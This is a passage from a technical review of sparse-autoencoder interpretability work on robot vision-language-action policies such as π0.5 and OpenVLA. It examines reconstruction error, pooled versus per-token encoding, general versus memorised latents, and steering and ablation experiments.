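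The comparison is imperfect because OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight steps of movement in a single pass, so there is no sequence of tokens in which one mistake can cause another. The 99.2% figure also seems to come from a favourable case, since the average over all 32 layers in the same paper is 80.1%, compared with 95.4% without an SAE.

Shifted bins are probably only part of the explanation. A shift to the neighbouring bin changes a command by less than 1% of its range, which would hardly stop an arm. OpenVLA treats the bins as separate words, so a wrong bin can be far from the right one, but such errors would probably make the arm jerk about. Commands that stay near zero step after step suggest a more systematic error. Perhaps the reconstruction loses the details of the current image and the policy falls back on a common default. Knowing which bins shifted, and by how much, would help to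 decide between these explanations, but neither team reports this.

Continuous actions don't guarantee that a policy will tolerate an SAE either. X-VLA, a model with about 0.9 billion parameters, generates continuous movements by flow matching, as π0.5 does. When Grant and colleagues inserted SAEs with a normalised error of only 0.008, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 50.6%.

Even π0.5 fails more often when too few SAE latents can be active at once. Grant and colleagues varied this number at two layers of the action expert. With 128 active latents, the policy succeeded in 205 of 240 rollouts, compared with 206 of 240 without an SAE. With 32, it succeeded in 109 of 240, compared with 210. Fewer active latents make a description easier to inspect, but using only 32 roughly halved the policy's success rate. With 64, success averaged 81.3% across all 18 layers of the expert, compared with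 the normal 89.9%. Jin and colleagues found a smaller loss with 64 active latents, but the teams had different dictionary sizes and baselines, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Pooled and per-token autoencoders

The SAEs discussed so far encode the vector at each token position separately. Pooling, which averages the vectors over all positions and encodes only the average, takes less compute. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (Swann et al.) uses pooling in its main experiments, combining image, text and other tokens into one vector. Its edits add a direction to the stream, so the pooled reconstruction never enters the policy. If an edit instead replaced the stream with that reconstruction, every position would receive the same decoded vector.

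Grant and colleagues tested pooling on five policies. On π0.5, they ran 1,440 rollouts for each type of SAE, covering all 18 layers of the action expert. The other policies included SmolVLA, an open model with 450 million parameters, and GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

| Policy | Success without SAE | Per-token SAE | Pooled SAE | Normalised error of per-token SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
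| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5 (action network) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 |

Pooling ruins π0.5 because it gives the same content to all 50 positions in the action expert, one for each future command in the chunk. Grant and colleagues say that this erases the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Pooling may also hinder denoising, because each position starts from its own random noise, which the expert has to identify to remove, and averaging over the 50 positions loses each position's noise.

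They stress that success collapsed even though the normalised error was at most 0.05. But they also explain that a pooled SAE learns to reconstruct the mean of the positions, so this error most likely measures how well it reproduces the average vector. If so, the SAE reconstructed the average accurately, and the damage came from the averaging itself, which the error doesn't measure.

SmolVLA may have been unaffected because Grant and colleagues replaced less of its residual stream. In the other four models, they overwrote the whole stream at the chosen layer. SmolVLA's code bypasses the place where this is usually done, so they overwrote only the output of the layer's feed-forward part (the half of a transformer layer that works on each position separately), which left everything the stream carried from earlier layers intact. A comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that this difference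 affects performance. At OpenVLA's last layer, on the Spatial suite, success was 83% with an SAE on the feed-forward output and 67% with one on the full stream.

The results for X-VLA and GR00T are harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues infer that the activations in these models differ little between positions. That would explain why pooling does no harm, but not why X-VLA does much better with a pooled SAE than with a per-token one.

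They also write that these two models tolerate pooling if the edit is residual-preserving. In single test conditions, residual-preserving edits raised success with a pooled SAE from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT. They did not try these edits on π0.5.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, which also describes replacement and gives 80.4% for X-VLA and 82.6% for GR00T. The single conditions might come from unusually bad layers, or one set of results might be mislabeled. A more basic problem is that the residual-preserving rule adds exactly zero when no latent is changed, so the policy runs as though there were no SAE, and success is high whatever the SAE has learned. The result shows that this way of writing back is safe, but not that a pooled SAE preserves the information the policy needs.

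The results for pooled SAEs in π0.5's backbone call for similar caution. On LIBERO's Object suite, where the policy's normal success rate was 87.5%, inserting these SAEs gave 0% success at layers 0 to 12, 5% at layer 13, and 60% to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that late activations vary little by position. But the backbone influences the arm only through its stored keys and values, and an edit after layer 14 can change these at only the three remaining layers. An edit after layer 17 can't change any of them, so even an inaccurate SAE there would not affect the arm.

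The effect of pooling can also depend on which signal must be preserved. X-VLA's representation of the instruction does not tolerate pooling, although its action network may. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced X-VLA's instruction with meaningless filler and added the average difference between its activations under the true instruction and under the filler. This restored the intended task in 50 of 90 rollouts. When they first passed the activations through a per-token SAE, the count was 54. With a pooled SAE and a pooled difference, it was 2.

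### Errors that change the action

Across the five policies, the reconstruction error of the per-token SAEs poorly predicted how much success the policy kept. OpenVLA-OFT had the largest error but kept most of its success, while X-VLA had one of the smallest and lost almost half. Grant and colleagues also tried a third type of SAE, trained with an extra loss that makes the codes of consecutive moments similar. On GR00T, its reconstruction error was slightly lower than the ordinary SAE's (0.008 versus 0.010), but the success rate was also lower (76.2% versus 80.0%). On X-VLA, success dropped to 23.5%, although the SAE explained at least 97% of the variance.

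Variance explained misses such failures because it counts errors in all directions equally. The later layers are sensitive to some directions and almost blind to others. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* gives a measure that takes this into account. For each recorded activation, compute the gradient $g$, which tells how much the log-probability of the policy's action tokens changes as the activation shifts in each dimension. A small reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ then changes the log-probability by about $g^\top e$. Squaring this and averaging over $N$ recorded gradients gives the Fisher-weighted error:

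$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g_n^\top e\big)^2 = e^\top F e, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top$$

The matrix $F$ is called the empirical Fisher matrix. An error perpendicular to every gradient is not penalized, however large it is, because to a first approximation it doesn't affect the action.

For example, suppose a stream has three dimensions and only the third affects the action, with gradient $g = (0, 0, 2)$. The errors $(0.2, 0.1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ have the same squared length, 0.30, so they reduce variance explained by the same amount. Their Fisher-weighted errors are 1.0 and 0.04.

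Something like this could explain the result at OpenVLA's layer 16. Only about 3% of the SAE's latents ever fired there, and these explained 99.9% of the variance, so the activations must vary mostly along a limited set of directions. If the details that determine the next movement lie in directions with little variance, an SAE can lose them and still explain almost all the variance.

The measure can also serve as a training objective, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes for MolmoAct2, an open VLA, with about 28 million pairs of activations and gradients per layer. A fifth of the objective's weight stays on ordinary squared error because the Fisher term alone would leave some directions unconstrained. The resulting featurizers (SAE-like networks in which a feature can span several dimensions) explained less variance on held-out recordings than ordinary ones, but replacing activations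 with the new featurizers' reconstructions changed the likelihood of the recorded actions less.

This evidence comes from recorded data, and nobody has yet shown that Fisher-weighted training would let OpenVLA pass a reconstruction-only test. The measure assumes small errors. It also averages over all timesteps, so it gives little weight to a direction that matters only in the few steps around a grasp, and it cannot capture how errors build up once the robot acts on them.

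Research on action tokenizers, which convert movements into tokens, offers a rough parallel. *ActionPiece* (2026) reports that a tokenizer's reconstruction accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.544 with the success of the resulting policy. The correlation is 0.681 for how well the tokenizer preserves which movements are close to each other. Accuracy matters in that setting, but other properties of the tokenizer may matter more.

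### Effects that come from the reconstruction

A replacement edit at OpenVLA's layer 16 stops the robot from completing its tasks even at a steering strength of zero, because inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction is enough to break the policy. If a researcher uses such an edit to turn up a latent labelled "grasping", a large difference from the normal policy therefore doesn't show that the latent had any effect. Comparing the edited run with a reconstruction-only run is also of little use at this layer, because the policy no longer does anything that an edit could improve or redirect.

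Reconstruction error can also look like a specific, intended effect. An arm that stalls before closing its gripper keeps it open for the whole rollout, which could explain Khan and colleagues' gripper result. Their text-trained SAE may well have reconstructed the policy's activations poorly, since Grant and colleagues found that SAEs transfer badly even between robots. At X-VLA's first layer, an SAE trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance in LIBERO runs but only 34% in runs with a different simulated arm. By the middle of the network, a LIBERO-trained SAE did no better on the second arm than always returning the average activation.

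Residual-preserving edits avoid the problem. Grant and colleagues write that the choice of write-back makes no difference for per-token SAEs, but this can't be right, because writing back the full reconstruction and preserving the residual differ by exactly the reconstruction error, with or without pooling. On OpenVLA, that error is enough to stall a policy that otherwise works.

The reconstruction-only test is still useful when a researcher makes only residual-preserving edits. Jin and colleagues used it to choose where to intervene, and settled on layer 31 for OpenVLA. When an SAE fails the test, its code is missing something the policy needs to act. A residual-preserving edit leaves that missing part in the stream, where the policy can still use it, but the researcher can't change it by editing latents.

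## What the latents represent: reusable skills and memorised demonstrations

An SAE gives a researcher a couple of thousand unlabelled directions for steering a model. To make a robot grasp or carry something on demand, the researcher would want latents that represent those actions wherever they occur. Swann and colleagues searched π0.5 and OpenVLA for such latents in March 2026. They found a few convincing ones and far more that seemed specific to particular scenes or demonstrations.

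### When a latent counts as interpretable

To interpret a latent, Swann and colleagues look at when it is active during an episode (one recorded attempt at a task). They call it interpretable if its activity consistently coincides with "an identifiable sensorimotor event or visual state", both within an episode and across episodes. This could be a bowl coming into view or the fingers closing on a handle.

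In a manual review of 120 randomly drawn latents, 20 from each of six SAEs, 95 (79%) were judged interpretable. The best SAE, for layer 5 of the π0.5 backbone on LIBERO, had 18 interpretable latents out of 20, and the worst had 14. The review covered a shallower and a deeper layer for each model and dataset. The deeper layer always had fewer interpretable latents (44 of 60 overall, against 51 of 60), though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

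The criterion is lenient. A latent that is active throughout a few demonstrations in one kitchen and inactive everywhere else would pass, because its activity matches a visual state, the sight of that kitchen. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this and treat interpretability as broader than generality, so the 79% can include latents that are specific to a few demonstrations. They later count only 32 of the 2,044 active latents at layer 5 on LIBERO as responding to something general. A random sample of 20 would contain at least one of these about a quarter of the time, so most or all of the 18 interpretable latents were probably specific to particular demonstrations.

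No one tested whether the labels could predict when the latents activate, as Cunningham and colleagues did with language models. Someone watching the video afterwards can usually find something that coincides with a burst of activity. Swann and colleagues say on the project page that a latent is not guaranteed to match a single human concept, and that they test this by looking at the episodes where the latent is most active and by steering with it. The figure of 95 out of 120 is based only on looking at episodes.

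### General and memorised latents

Swann and colleagues call a latent general if it responds to the same meaningful event across diverse episodes, and memorised if it is tuned to a specific episode, scene or narrow version of a task. Inspecting thousands of latents by eye would take too long, so they describe each one with four numbers, which they compute from recorded demonstrations without running the robot.

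Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the latent is active at least once:

$$c = \frac{\text{episodes with any activity}}{\text{all episodes}}$$

The onset count is how many times the latent switches on during an episode. To avoid counting flicker, Swann and colleagues track an on/off state $s_t$ that turns on only when the activation $f(x_t)$ exceeds 0.1 and turns off only when it returns to zero:

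$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_t) > 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x_t) = 0 \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad o = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\, s_t - s_{t-1})$$

Activation magnitude is the latent's highest value in an episode. Relative run length is the average number of steps it stays on after each onset, divided by the episode's length $T$:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{o}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

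They average the last three over the episodes in which the latent is active, which gives $\bar o$, $\bar a$ and $\bar\ell$.

An imaginary latent has the values 0, 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 over a ten-step episode. It switches on at the third step and stays on through the fifth, because 0.05 is too low to switch it on but not low enough to switch it off. It is on again for the eighth and ninth steps. It therefore has two onsets, a peak of 0.4 and an average run of 2.5 steps, which gives a relative run length of 0.25.

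General latents should activate in short bursts in many episodes, while memorised ones should stay active for long stretches of a few. The clearest examples of general latents, from layer 5 on LIBERO, fit this pattern well. F1129 activates when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. F1902 is active while the robot carries the object, and its activation rises roughly linearly as the goal gets nearer. F128 activates before the grasp, when the gripper is above the target, and grows stronger as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. All three are active in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the scene or object.

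The more varied DROID recordings gave similar latents. One of them, F158, activates at transitions between stages of a task. In an episode where the robot moved eight bottles, it activated 16 times, each time as a bottle entered the wrist camera's view or the goal plate became visible during a grasp. Another, F586, responds to pinching thin objects such as plate edges and sugar packets, and about half as strongly to grasping cans and blocks.

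These latents are a small minority in every model that Swann and colleagues examined:

| Model and recordings | Layers | Active latents | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
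| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

### A classifier trained on thirty latents

The counts in the table come from a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the four measures into a probability:

$$P(\text{general}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q}}$$

Here the score $q$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the four measures. Swann and colleagues fitted one classifier for LIBERO and one for DROID, each to 30 hand-labelled latents from a single layer, 15 of each kind. When they held out each latent in turn and predicted it from the other 29, the LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29 right.

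The classifier's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the people labelling the latents also consulted summary measures, including onset count and coverage, and left out every latent that seemed ambiguous. The classifier therefore used those measures to predict labels that partly depended on them, and only in easy cases. Swann and colleagues describe generality as a spectrum. For example, one DROID latent is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds more weakly to chessboards elsewhere.

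Because they published the coefficients, anyone can work out how the classifiers would treat other latents. The two scores are:

$$q_{\text{LIBERO}} = 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell - 4.20$$

$$q_{\text{DROID}} = 0.74\,\bar o + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,\bar a - 1.04\,\bar\ell - 1.78$$

The table applies them to three invented latents, each with a peak activation of 0.2. With the usual cut-off, a value above 0.5 means the latent is general.

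| Invented latent | LIBERO classifier | DROID classifier |
|---|---|---|
| On once in 1% of episodes, for 90% of the episode | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| On once in every episode, for 10% of the episode | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| On three times in 1% of episodes, for 10% each time | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The first row is a clear example of a memorised latent, and both classifiers label it correctly. The second latent is active in every episode, so it isn't specific to any of them, but the LIBERO classifier labels it memorised because it activates only once per episode. Both classifiers label the third latent general, although it is active in only one episode out of a hundred. Swann and colleagues say that their method probably undercounts general latents. It could also overcount them, and the published results don't show which error is more common.

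Swann and colleagues give two real examples of the undercount. F1939 on LIBERO is active in 73% of episodes, always within the first 20 steps, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. F1381 on DROID seems to represent grasping a lid. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instruction contains the word "lid", whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It is also active in 336 other episodes, some of which involve lids that the instruction doesn't mention, such as opening a pot. They don't report how many of the 336 involve lids, so the label may be too narrow. In episodes where F1381 is active, it stays active for 99% of the episode on average, which fits the presence of a lid better than the act of grasping one.

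Both examples have an onset count of exactly 1, even though their average peaks, 0.037 and 0.065, are below the 0.1 needed for an onset. Perhaps the software counts at least one onset in every active episode. If so, a weak latent could activate several times in an episode and still get a count of 1, which would make it more likely to be classed as memorised.

Swann and colleagues advise readers to compare the shares between datasets rather than take them at face value. They see a clear pattern of larger and more varied training data giving more general latents. This is plausible, since LIBERO has 40 tasks in about 20 visual environments and their DROID sample has 1,545 tasks. But they used different classifiers for the two datasets, and the second row of the table shows that one classifier can label a latent memorised when the other labels it general. The comparison with OpenVLA has a different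 problem. They list the model as fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, but they recorded its activations on the Goal suite. If the listing is correct, a latent tied to one Goal episode can't come from memorising that episode in training.

*Beyond Task Success*, a follow-up from June 2026, moves away from the two-way split. It keeps the four measures, adds three more, and trains a multi-class classifier on latents that people have checked. It applies this method to VLAs and to policies that also predict future images.

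### Whose memory it is

A scene-specific latent is weak evidence that the policy has memorised its demonstrations, because the SAE may be responsible for it. The LIBERO recordings contain 1,693 episodes, and the SAE has 2,048 latents. With so many latents for so few scenes, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by reserving some of them for particular scenes. It could do this even for a policy that had memorised nothing, since any network with visual input produces different activations in different kitchens. The policy may well have memorised its demonstrations, however, as π0.5 does badly when familiar objects move.

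Pooling probably makes this worse. Swann and colleagues' main SAEs encode only the average over all token positions. Most of these positions, 768 in π0.5, hold image patches, and most patches show the table and background, while a cup fills only a few. The average must therefore depend much more on the scene than on what the gripper is doing to the cup. They averaged partly to save space, because keeping every position would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for one layer on DROID.

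They also tried a finer version, with one average per camera and a separate vector for each word of the instruction. This produced latents such as F225, which is active on the nouns in an instruction but not on the images. But fewer than ten latents per layer showed signs of generality, and these were often most active on words like "the" and "and". So the averaging does not seem to have hidden many reusable skills, although even this version averaged each image into one vector.

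A useful control would be to run the classifier on a network not trained on robot data. Swann and colleagues came close to this by training an SAE on SigLIP, the pretrained image encoder that π0.5 builds on. Its latents were active more densely than π0.5's and did not activate in bursts at grasps and placements, which supports their view that latents like F128 come from robot training. However, they compared the patterns on only one episode and did not report what share of SigLIP's latents counts as memorised. If that share were also around 98%, the figure for π0.5 would be weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

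The latents seem to reflect the activations rather than the SAE's random initialisation. Swann and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same LIBERO activations with different random seeds, and the most active latents followed similar patterns over time in all of them during an example episode.

### Steering with two general latents

Nothing so far shows that the policy uses these latents. F128 might represent the intention to line up a grasp, or it might only indicate that an object is centred in the wrist camera's image. Swann and colleagues tested F128 and F1902 by adding each latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone. They applied the edit from the tenth step of a simulated LIBERO episode to the end. The robot carried out five actions from each chunk before the policy received a new observation.

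They tried F128, the pre-grasp latent, on three tasks: moving a black bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. The arm went to the right object each time and then hovered above it without picking it up.

Editing F1902, the carrying latent, instead made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. This happened on the bowl and soup tasks and on a third task, putting a white mug on a plate. In the soup task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it out of the way.

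One explanation that fits both results is that the latents represent which stage of the task the policy has reached. Adding F128 at every step would then keep the policy at the stage just before a grasp, so it never grasps. With F1902, the policy behaves as though it already has the object. On this reading, the edits disrupt the order in which the robot does things it can already do, such as lining up a grasp or moving to a basket, rather than switching on a skill in the everyday sense.

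The F1902 result is more persuasive than the F128 result. Swann and colleagues observed that π0.5 usually kept approaching relevant objects and trying to grasp them even under strong edits, so F128 may not have caused the approach in the F128 runs. The hovering might also have another cause, since an edit that spoiled the grasp in some other way could leave the arm above the object. General damage seems less likely to explain the F1902 runs, in which the arm went past the object to the correct destination on three different tasks.

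These runs are only a demonstration, though, because the March version of the paper does not give their success rates, number of attempts or steering strength. It also has no random-direction control on the same tasks, so readers cannot tell how often an arbitrary edit would make the arm hover or skip the grasp.

In a separate experiment, Swann and colleagues picked ten latents at random at each of eight layers, added each at a strength of 300 in five episodes, and measured how far the edit displaced the gripper. The first layer of the action expert gave by far the largest displacements, and the effect fell quickly with depth. Backbone layers had less effect than expert layers at the same depth, and the last backbone layer, whose output the model discards, had none. These results don't show whether F128 does anything that a random latent at layer 5 would not.

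Steering with some memorised latents moved the arm in a fixed direction, while steering with others seemed to make the robot replay a memorised movement. A latent evidently doesn't have to be general to affect the robot, but a replayed movement is of little use in a new scene.

The March tests were all in simulation. According to Grant and colleagues, a later version of the work, for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, uses SAE latents in π0.5 to steer which object a real DROID robot chooses when the instruction is empty. They don't describe the experimental design or give any numbers. If their summary is right, this is a clear advance in both the behaviour and the setting.

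The empty instruction makes the result easier to obtain, though, because the edit does not have to overrule a command. It also makes the unsteered baseline important, because a robot without an instruction may favour one object anyway. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on LIBERO with no instruction, 500 times per suite, and it still completed the intended task 55.0% of the time on the Spatial suite and 31.6% on the Object suite. On the Goal suite, where the scene gives less indication of what to do, the rate was 5.8%. The relevant measure is therefore how much more often the robot picks the intended object with the edit on than with it off.

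### Why a clear latent can be a poor control

F128 and F1902 are not typical, even among latents with a clear meaning. Swann and colleagues report that "many clean features exhibit limited or unpredictable causal impact" when steered. They don't say how many, so their work doesn't show what share of the 32 general latents at layer 5 would be useful for steering. They suggest two explanations. The action expert's flow matching may transform an edit in complicated ways, and a latent can predict a behaviour without causing it.

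The construction of an SAE makes such a mismatch easy to understand. People name a latent from its activation value, which depends on its encoder weights $w_i$. Steering pushes the stream along its decoder direction $d_i$. For a small edit, the change in an output number $y$, such as the command to close the gripper, is roughly

$$\Delta y \approx \alpha\, g^\top d_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to the stream. The encoder weights don't appear in this formula, and the SAE's training never uses $g$. A latent whose direction is perpendicular to $g$ could be active at every grasp in the dataset, and adding it would still do nothing to the gripper.

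Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), draw a similar distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, and output features, which have an effect on the output that people can understand. The usual way of choosing latents, by looking at the inputs that activate them, can't distinguish the two. They are easy to confuse in a robot policy because the robot's actions soon appear in its camera images. After the fingers close, the next image shows closed fingers, so a latent that only detects closed fingers in the image will look like a grasping latent.

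Large edits are also harder to predict, because the formula holds only for small ones. F1902 normally rises as the object nears its goal. An edit that adds the same amount at every step, even when the gripper is empty and far away, creates combinations of latent value and situation that may never have occurred in training. The policy's response to these may not match the latent's label.

A policy may also hold the same information in several places. Grant and colleagues removed single latents associated with a concept, such as an object or a type of motion. Depending on the model, this had no effect on the task in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, which they attribute to redundancy. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of such removals lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The policy clearly depends on these latents, but that does not show that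 editing them can control what it does.

An SAE can itself create redundancy by splitting one property across several similar latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. Some lower-ranked latents had directions similar to that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour, and these steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. If "about to grasp" is split this way in π0.5, turning up F128 alone would strengthen only part of it.

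*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found a similar gap in another robot policy, Octo, without editing any activations. Octo's SAE latents tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The paper then used these latents to score several sampled action chunks, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The scores went up, but the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes, compared with three of four using the same sampler without the scores and four of four running normally. Four episodes are too few to show that the scores did harm, but they gave no sign that the scores helped.

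## Which latents change the robot's behaviour

A latent has a causal effect if editing it changes what the robot does over a closed-loop rollout. Some effects support much stronger claims than others. For example, a latent might be active whenever a robot lifts a bowl. If removing it stops the robot from lifting the bowl, the edit has broken a behaviour. The policy evidently depends on something the latent carries, but that may have nothing to do with lifting. If turning the latent up makes the robot lift the bowl higher and still finish the task, the edit has adjusted the behaviour. If turning it up makes the robot lift a bowl it would otherwise have left alone, the edit has produced the behaviour. An operator could use the latent as a command only in this last case.

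Jin and colleagues found it easy to break π0.5's behaviour but hard to adjust it predictably. Their one attempt to produce a behaviour failed.

### Choosing latents from the robot's motion

A simulated rollout takes one to two minutes on a GPU, and the SAE for OpenVLA's last layer has about 2,600 live latents. Testing each one in 50 rollouts would take thousands of hours for a single LIBERO suite. Jin and colleagues therefore rank the latents by what happens at important moments in a task and test only the top few. They pick those moments from the robot's motion alone, so the choice does not depend on the SAE.

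To find the moments, they record 50 unedited rollouts of each task and apply an existing method, Automatic Waypoint Extraction, to the path of the end-effector, the hand at the end of the arm. The method finds the smallest set of points on the path such that straight lines between them stay close to the whole path. These points, called keyframes, fall where the arm changes course, which it often does around a grasp or a release. Each rollout has about four to seven keyframes. An event that doesn't bend the path, such as an object slipping during a steady carry, gets no keyframe.

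They then group the keyframes of each task into events by comparing the camera images around each keyframe, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the rollout has progressed, with most weight on the images. Position alone does not reliably distinguish events, because a robot may grasp one thing and release another at nearly the same spot. They keep an event only if it occurs in at least half of the task's rollouts, which leaves 173 of 230 events for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5. A vision-language model writes a short description of each OpenVLA event, but the descriptions do not affect the ranking.

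The score of a latent depends on how its value changes around an event, from five steps before to five steps after. Jin and colleagues compare these 11 values with three templates: a pulse that peaks at the event, a step up and a step down. Each template $q$ has a mean of zero and a length of 1. If $z_\delta$ is the latent's value $\delta$ steps from the event and $\bar z$ is its average over the window, the score is

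$$s^q = \max\Big(\sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}(z_\delta-\bar z)\,q(\delta),\ 0\Big)$$

They average the scores within each rollout, take the best template, then average over rollouts and finally over all events in the suite. They call the result the event-aligned ranking.

The table shows how the score works for four invented latents, with a shorter window of five steps.

| Values around the event | Average | Pulse score | Step-up score |
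|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 20, 20, 22, 20, 20 | 20.4 | 1.43 | 0.73 |

A latent that is always equally active scores zero, however strong it is. The score depends on the size of the change as well as its shape, so the fourth latent ranks above the third even though the fourth's value rises by only a tenth. Averaging over all events also favours latents that respond a little to many events over those that respond strongly to one. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a latent is specific to any one event.

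For comparison, Jin and colleagues also rank latents by their average activity near events and by their average activity over whole rollouts. These two rankings have nearly the same latents at the top. In OpenVLA, only 5% of these latents are also among the top event-aligned latents, compared with 48% in π0.5. As a final comparison, they draw live latents at random from those not selected under any of the rankings.

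### Removing one latent at a time

In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues set a single latent to zero throughout a rollout, using the residual-preserving scaling rule with $\alpha = 0$. They tested the top five latents of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. The table gives the average success rate over these latents and the four LIBERO suites.

| Network | Layer | No edit | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active overall | Random |
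|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
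| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The event-aligned ranking is most useful on OpenVLA. Removing one of the ranking's top latents lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 points for the most active latents. Removing a random latent raised success by 0.7 points, which is noise. So the timing of a latent's activity helps predict whether removing it will lower success. The effect varied a lot between latents, with three of the top five accounting for nearly all of the drop.

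The edits to OpenVLA also changed rollouts that still succeeded, an effect that success rates don't measure. Jin and colleagues compared the path of the end-effector in edited and unedited rollouts from the same starting state on the Spatial suite. When both rollouts succeeded, removing an event-aligned latent changed the path by 4.5 cm on average, and removing a random one changed it by 1.8 cm.

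### Why the backbone resists

Removing a single latent from π0.5's backbone has little effect. The largest average drop in the table is 2.8 points. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's indirect connection to the arm, since attention blends the backbone's stored keys and values over hundreds of image patches and words, and a change to one latent is only a small part of that blend.

They tested this further by removing 16 active latents at once, chosen at random, with three different draws:

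| Suite | No edit | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.0% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 53.3% | 88.7% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 8.0% | 79.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 92.8% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 94.7% |

The damage mostly shrinks with depth, as one would expect, because a later edit can alter the keys and values of fewer layers.

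The collapse on the Goal suite at layer 0 is the most interesting result. All ten tasks in this suite use the same scene and objects, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In the videos, the arm still moved sensibly but often carried out a different task from the suite. The removal seems to have damaged the policy's ability to follow the instruction but not its motor control. This makes the backbone a more promising place to change what the robot does than the single-latent results suggest, though random removal gives no control over which task the robot does instead.

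### Sensitivity without selectivity

In the action expert, removing almost any top-ranked latent stops the robot from completing any task. In one example from layer 17, the unedited policy put a bowl on a plate in 97 steps, while the edited policy swung the arm about until the rollout timed out at 220 steps.

An edit that disrupts every behaviour shows only that the policy is sensitive to the edited latents, not that they represent the key movements of the task. To show that a latent is selective, meaning that it serves one behaviour and not others, an edit would have to disrupt that behaviour and spare the rest. The three rankings use different criteria, yet editing the latents chosen by each causes near-total failure, so these failures are no evidence that event timing identifies anything special in the expert.

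Random latents did much less harm, lowering success by between 0.7 and 23.4 points depending on the layer. The individual results suggest that most of them are harmless and a few make the policy fail completely. Each suite has its own SAE, so each figure for a random latent averages over four different latents. At layer 11, one set of four lowered average success by 24.9 points and the other two sets hardly changed it. Average success would fall by about 24 points if the policy failed every task in one suite, so probably one of the 12 random latents caused such a failure and the other 11 did nothing. At layer 5, each of the three sets lowered average success by between 21 and 25 points, which would fit three of the 12 latents causing complete failure.

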